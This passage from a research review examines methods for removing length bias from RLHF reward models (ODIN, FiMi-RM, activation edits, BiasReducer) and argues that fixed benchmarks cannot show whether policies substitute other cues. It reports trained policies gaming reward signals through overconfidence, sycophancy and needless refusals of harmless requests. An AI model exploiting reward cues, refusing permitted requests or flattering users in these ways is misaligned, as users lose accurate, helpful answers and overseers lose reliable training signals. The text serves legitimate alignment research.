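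In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tried a method that doesn't require measuring length. They trained a main reward model and a "bias-only" model together on a combined score, then discarded the bias-only model. That model was smaller, had a higher learning rate and received noisy input, so that it would pick up whatever was easiest to learn. The method assumes that the spurious cue is easier to learn than quality.

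Accuracy on Anthropic's data rose slightly, from 66.9% to 67.5%. The rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another. The bias-only model reached 66.7% accuracy in the ablation, so it had learned much more than length. This may be why the method had so little effect on accuracy and on the correlation with length.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses causal regularisation. It sorts responses into bins by length and adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss whenever the distribution of scores differs between bins. Because the penalty covers the whole distribution, it can catch curved relationships between length and score that a correlation misses. Like ODIN's penalty, however, it would penalise a perfect reward model if longer responses were better on average. A second version compares the bins separately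 among chosen and rejected responses, so long responses can keep a higher average score if labellers choose them more often.

For length, Wang, Zhao and colleagues report how trained policies performed but not the reward models' pairwise accuracy, so we don't know whether removing the cue lowered it. The closest accuracy figures they give are for a different cue. They altered sets of reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic, then trained policies to classify the reviews. On film reviews, the simple penalty raised average accuracy from about 74% to 88%, while the version with separate comparisons reduced the bias further but lowered accuracy to about 59%. On restaurant reviews, both versions scored above 94%, well ahead of the ordinary model, so the effect of removing more of a cue evidently depends on the dataset.

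FiMi-RM, the method of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also requires the user to identify length as the cue, but not to specify the shape of the bias. It first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict that model's scores from length alone, which gives a curve that can be nonlinear. Finally, the two train in alternating rounds. The reward model trains further on the preference pairs with a penalty for scores that correlate with the curve, and the small network updates the curve. The researchers compared FiMi-RM with ODIN and with a simple length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount per unit of length, training all the models on 30,000 rm-static pairs.

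| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: overall | Longer won | Shorter won | Gemma2-9B: overall | Longer won | Shorter won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The loss of accuracy is negligible here. FiMi-RM's accuracy fell 0.4 points with Qwen and rose 0.9 points with Gemma, even though the longer response was preferred in 58% of the test pairs. ODIN's accuracy did not change with Qwen and rose 1.4 points with Gemma.

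Removing a cue can raise accuracy if the model relied on it too much. On a test set like this one, a small length bonus that only decides close calls improves accuracy, but a larger one also overrides correct judgements about quality. This may have happened in the ordinary Gemma model, which was right less than half the time when the shorter response was the preferred one.

The bias-fitting paper treats the drop in accuracy on pairs where the longer response was preferred as proof that the model has discarded a shortcut, noting that ranking by length alone would score 100% on those pairs without any understanding. Bu and colleagues count the same kind of drop as failure. The drop alone is not enough to establish either conclusion.

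Equal accuracy on pairs where the longer response won and pairs where the shorter one won isn't necessarily the right goal either. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and worse in 40%, always by 1 point, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A perfect judge of quality that ignores length would agree with 80% of the labels when the longer response won and 64% when the shorter one did. Labelling errors favour the shorter response more often because it is more often the worse one. Forcing the two accuracies to match would make this judge worse. The gap could be read as bias when Cai and colleagues had the same pairs rewritten in both directions, but it can't be here because the two groups contain different pairs.

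### Corrections to a finished reward model

Scores can also be adjusted afterwards, without changing training. The simplest adjustment is again a length penalty. Huang and colleagues' more flexible method corrects for the overall relationship between score and length. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) compared both with their own method, which changes the model's internal activations.

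They start with five measurable features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values, so the activations no longer vary between responses. They use the labels of the 500 examples to choose how many neurons to replace. The table shows the results for FsfairX, one of their two reward models.

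| Correction | RewardBench, longer is better | RewardBench, shorter is better | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron replacement | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

On RewardBench, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in the group where the longer response wins and raised it by 7.2 points in the other. By the formula above, it would raise overall accuracy on any mixture of the two groups in which the longer response wins in fewer than about 81% of pairs. Overall accuracy can hide large changes in what a model prefers. The correction by Huang and colleagues left overall accuracy on RM-Bench unchanged, but it turned a model that strongly favoured elaborate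 answers into one that favoured plain ones. *One Bias After Another* reports the same overcorrection in several released models.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the trade-off, but in FsfairX it does so only because it has almost no effect. They replaced fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, and every score in the table moved by less than a point. When the model labelled new pairs, it preferred the longer response 63.2% of the time before the change and 63.4% after it. In the other reward model, GRM, they replaced 1.7% of the neurons. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the hard split and fell by 0.5 on the easy one, which is a real but modest improvement. The length penalty raised accuracy by 5.6 points on the hard split and lowered it by 2.7 on the easy one.

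BiasReducer (2026) edits only the last layer of the reward model, which turns an internal representation $h$ of the response into a score $w\cdot h$. Liu, Miao and colleagues begin with seven attributes, among them length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. An auxiliary network learns to detect each one, using text measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewrites that add or remove the attribute. From this they compute a direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move as the attribute increases, and change the last layer to

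$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the score no longer varies linearly with the network's signal for that attribute. A smaller value removes part of the dependence, and a larger one reverses it. For each attribute, BiasReducer keeps the strongest edit that lowers accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by no more than 2 points. For a new set of responses, it picks up to four of these edits based on how much the scores depend on each attribute, without using any preference labels. The developers must therefore list the possible cues in advance, but they don't need to know which ones matter for a particular dataset.

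They also ran the most direct comparison between editing a model and constructing data. They fine-tuned one copy of each of five released reward models on mismatched pairs in the style of RRM, and another copy on rewritten pairs that targeted the same attributes as the edits. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Benchmark | Original | Mismatched pairs | Rewritten pairs | BiasReducer |
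|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard split | 52.5% | 56.7% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

Editing performs better on average, though the mismatched pairs did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models and don't require a list of cues. Liu, Miao and colleagues adapted RRM to models that had already finished training, so the comparison doesn't quite test the original method.

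A more serious limitation is that the table shows only the benefit of each method, since penalizing length too much can't lower a model's accuracy on the hard split or Arena-StyleConflict. Some of the edits did overcorrect. For the smallest reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer selected a length edit with $\lambda=1.5$. On its own, this edit reverses the score's dependence on the length signal and leaves it half as strong as before.

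The 2-point limit offers some protection, but it applies only to average accuracy. On an evenly split set, a model could lose 10 points where the longer response is better, gain 6 where the shorter one is better, and still pass. Data construction had no such limit, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy on ordinary pairs after fine-tuning. RRM's loss on reasoning in its original experiments suggests that such a loss of accuracy can matter, even when it has little to do with length.

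The limit made a difference for one model, the 8-billion-parameter GRM. A single edit with $\lambda=1$ would have raised its accuracy on the hard split by 22.8 points, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 points. The strongest edit within the limit raised accuracy on the hard split by only 9.2 points.

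## Does a reduction in measured bias survive optimisation?

When a correction makes a reward model less sensitive to length, the policy's answers usually get shorter. Hardly anyone has checked whether the answers also get better, or whether the policy has picked up another spurious cue in place of length.

Bu and colleagues' WebGPT experiment shows that a fixed set of test pairs can reveal little about the policy a reward model will produce. Length balancing and ODIN produced reward models with similar accuracy and almost no correlation with length, but the survey by Lamparth and colleagues reports that the policies trained on them were much less alike. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with balancing in 25% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 45%. When the ODIN policy was compared with the ordinary one, the figures were 28% and 31%. Answers averaged 198 tokens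 before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, they averaged 261 with the ordinary reward model, 206 with ODIN and 125 with balancing. These are single training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

### When another cue takes over

Developers normally test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that the model scores highly, which may be unlike any in the test set. Reward models respond to many cues, which correlate with one another and partly with quality. Removing the reward for length leaves the other cues rewarded, and some of them may become easier to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

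A policy penalised for length could plausibly raise its reward by sounding confident instead. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedging also makes answers longer. Dropping hedges can therefore raise the policy's reward in two ways, whether or not its answers are correct.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised for the corrected scores with the one optimised for the original scores. They check whether average true quality rose or fell, and whether the average level of any other spurious cue changed.

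| | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

(If quality stays the same, a change in another cue still counts as substitution. If nothing else changes either, the correction simply made no difference that matters.)

### Identical test results, four different outcomes

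Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, while the true reward is quality alone. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set. A correction that removes the length term reduces the correlation between score and length there from 0.58 to zero, and raises pairwise accuracy in judging quality from 70% to 75%.

What happens next depends on the starting policy. If the features of its answers have averages of zero and follow a joint normal distribution, the optimised policy's average for feature $\phi_j$ is

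$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\phi_j,\,r),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ the KL penalty coefficient, set to 1 here. A feature can thus rise or fall because it correlates with something else that the score rewards. The table shows four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four.

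| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Average confidence, original → corrected | Average quality, original → corrected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer answers are more hesitant, so rewarding length had kept confidence down, and removing that reward raises it. Quality falls because the longer answers were also slightly better. Average length drops by exactly one standard deviation in all four cases, so checking that answers got shorter would not distinguish the cases either.

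Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no score computed on the fixed test set can separate the four outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response. More test pairs, or extra categories for other biases, would not help, because the starting policy determines the outcome and the test set contains no information about that policy.

In their version, length and confidence are positively correlated, so the correction lowers confidence. They also count this as a switch to another cue, because their definition requires only that the cue change. That seems too broad, since a policy that becomes less overconfident has not replaced one bias with another, and most developers would welcome the change. The proof doesn't depend on this case, because it works equally well with the negative correlations used above.

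They also prove that measuring the two optimised policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which refer only to the policies' quality and spurious cues, so the result is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. Measuring everything on the list is difficult because it includes true quality and every spurious cue of interest.

Sampling the test responses from the starting policy avoids the impossibility result, because one can then weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would produce. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that the estimate becomes unreliable if optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

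Ordinary benchmarks are still useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the success of the optimised policies was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. So a fixed benchmark is a decent guide to which reward models are better on average, though it can't reliably show whether a particular correction worked.

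### Smaller scores can look like less bias

Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters in reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving every score has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. In the earlier example, where a long answer scores 0.41 points higher than a short one, the optimised policy writes the long answer 98% of the time at $\beta=0.1$. Halving the scores lowers that share to below 90%, although the reward model still ranks every pair the same way.

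Constructed data can cause this kind of shrinkage, since imperfect ties can reduce the weights on quality and length by the same proportion. The resulting policy would lengthen its answers less, and its developers might conclude that the data had removed length bias, even though the trade-off between length and quality had not changed. Also testing with best-of-N selection would help expose the mistake, because it depends only on the ranking. Reporting the spread of scores before and after the correction, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, takes less work.

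### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They scored the answers with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

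They then asked the policies questions from TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers, and had them estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between this stated confidence and actual accuracy. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test. The last row shows how often a policy abandoned a correct answer after a user questioned it, a measure of sycophancy.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
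|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, the policy became more confident and was wrong more often. The unpenalised runs kept the original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Judged only by length and MMLU, the penalty would have looked like a success. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

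The loss of accuracy is convincing, although the 95% interval for the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs must have varied a good deal. The evidence that confidence replaced length as the spurious cue is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the gap between them grew mostly because more answers were wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model came to reward confidence more strongly in these policies' answers, but inferred it from other research on reward models. The penalty may instead have overcorrected, so that pressure to be brief damaged the policy's free-form answers and the small rise in confidence was a side effect.

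The harm also depends on the size of the penalty. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because it cut them off at 256 tokens. The smaller penalty made answers slightly shorter than they were before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish reliably from noise. The larger penalty made answers much shorter than they were before training and did serious harm. A correction that removes only the length added by training might do much less damage.

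### Would changed training data do the same?

This experiment changed the reward directly, not the training data. A penalty lowers the reward for each token, useful or not, and does not change the reward model's other preferences. Retraining on different pairs can change any of those preferences, for better or worse.

The worked example still applies however the length term was removed. If retraining on constructed pairs produced the same corrected scores, the same four outcomes would follow. The penalty experiment can't show how often that happens in practice.

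Some kinds of constructed data should be more prone to substitution than others. Balancing pairs by length leaves correlated cues such as bulleted lists in place, and the new reward model may put more weight on them. Mismatched prompts leave the policy fewer cues to switch to, because they make every property of the text that doesn't depend on the prompt, including confidence, less predictive. But they do this only in comparisons with off-topic responses, so the reward model could still favour confidence or length among on-topic answers.

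There are hints that correcting for one bias can lead to more refusals. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted preference pairs against elaborate style, their reward model began to favour short refusals of harmless requests. Lamparth and colleagues say this could be a shift to a new cue or a loss of useful information, and the original experiment cannot distinguish the two. They also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained policies with a length penalty and found that the remaining fault was excessive caution, including needless refusals. Miao and colleagues gave only examples of this and did not compare rates with an unpenalised policy. Still, refusing is an easy way to be brief, so it is sensible to check for refusals after any correction for length.

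Conversely, a change in data can improve the policy while barely changing the reward model's accuracy on the test set. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that wrote *Loose lips sink ships*. Fine-tuning a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its accuracy by at most one point, yet people found the resulting policy's answers useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%.

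### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote *One Bias After Another*, also re-tested that paper's edit to internal activations and the curve-fitting method of Huang and colleagues. Both methods correct a reward model after it has been trained. Five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers written by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

On chat prompts, Huang and colleagues' method nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but slightly strengthened the correlation within prompts. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers selected by the corrected models won against those selected by the original models between 48.2% and 51.2% of the time. Two of the five corrected models were significantly better than before, two were significantly worse and one was unchanged.

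The method did no better on school mathematics problems. The average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and all five corrected models favoured longer solutions, whereas most had come to favour shorter answers in chat. One possible reason is that harder problems lead to longer solutions with lower scores. A curve fitted across all problems would then show scores falling with length, and the correction would add points to longer solutions. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the others changed by less than a percentage point.

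The activation edit did better on the same problems. It reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation to 0.007 and raised mean accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The gain came entirely from DeBERTa, the only model with a strong length bias. The other four had little bias to remove, and their accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less.

The differences in win rate for Huang and colleagues' method are all under two points, and length still affects the measure itself. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by telling it how long its answers should be. The re-tests also tracked only length, so they cannot show whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution. Selecting from 64 answers is a milder test than training a policy, and *One Bias After Another* left open how far policies learn these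 biases during RLHF.

### What the data-construction papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and concluded that none reports enough evidence to establish that its correction succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in some cases the drop appeared only in later re-tests. Twelve reported better results after optimisation but did not track enough other cues. The remaining thirteen either did not optimise a policy or did not isolate the effect of the correction.

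The table covers the works in the survey that changed how reward models' training pairs were chosen, weighted or built.

| Work | Change to the data | Optimisation | Quality compared with no correction | Cues tracked besides length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Balanced by length | Reinforcement learning | Better on StackExchange, worse on RLCD | None |
| Bu and colleagues | Balanced by length | Reinforcement learning | Worse | None |
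| Liu and colleagues (RRM) | Mismatched prompts and ties | Best-of-N, DPO | Better | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Rewritten responses | Reinforcement learning | Better | None |
| Srivastava and colleagues (Crome) | Rewritten responses and ties | Best-of-N, DPO | Better | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Cai and colleagues | Pairs with length instructions | Reinforcement learning | Better | None |
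| Wang, Donoway and Murfet | Reweighted pairs | None | Not measured | Not measured |

On this evidence, simple balancing performed worst after optimisation, and every method that constructed new pairs did better than no correction. The comparison is a little unfair to balancing, because Bu and colleagues tested it as a baseline for their own method, whereas the methods that constructed new pairs were tested by their own developers.

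Crome comes closest to the kind of evidence Lamparth and colleagues ask for. With best-of-N, the responses it selected refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than those selected by the ordinary reward model, at every N tested. This increase is small enough to accept if the answers are otherwise better, but it would go unnoticed if nobody measured refusals. RRM deserves slightly more credit than the table suggests, because Liu and colleagues tested it with a planted phrase. They chose the phrase themselves, though, so the test does not show which natural cues the policy might exploit.

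Some corrections may have worked even though none was certified. Most of these papers lack the necessary measurements, and the standard is strict. A successful correction must leave every other spurious cue unchanged, within a margin of error, and Lamparth and colleagues deliberately make no adjustment for the number of cues. With 95% margins and five independent cues, a correction that changed none of them would still have a 23% chance of failing on at least one. Measuring more cues therefore raises the chance of finding an apparent substitution.

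### Following several biases at once

Recent studies have begun to examine more than one bias, but they rarely compare policies trained with and without a correction. Li and colleagues' method targets several complex biases in the reward model, but the survey classes its result as undetermined because the evidence does not separate reduced bias from better downstream performance. Umer and colleagues (2026) trained policies on several dimensions of preference and got better results than with a single score, but length was the only other feature they reported.

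Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO to satisfy written checklists, then had judges rate its answers without the checklists. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the ratings rose for completeness but fell for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single run with no attempt to correct a bias, but it shows that a policy can improve on the quality its reward emphasises while getting worse on others.

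The relationship between length and sycophancy is especially uncertain. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also made it worse on the other, which suggests that correcting for length could help with both. But Lamparth and colleagues found that more sycophantic answers were shorter. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to online forum posts whose readers had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for the model and the post. If shorter answers tend to be more flattering, selecting for brevity could increase sycophancy. In the GRPO runs, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

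### What a convincing test would include

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, starting from at least two policies with different origins. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria, and the MMLU result above is a good reason to use more than one test.

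If quality falls, they suggest repeating the correction at partial strength. If a weaker correction works better than none, the original was too strong. If no strength helps, the cue probably carried information that the reward model needed. For constructed data, the nearest equivalent would be varying the share of constructed pairs, but this also changes what else the model learns.

Testing this way can rule out substitution only among the cues that someone has measured. But much of it would take little extra work, because the teams that reported win rates had already generated answers from their corrected and uncorrected policies. They could have measured hedging, refusals and flattery in those answers without further training.
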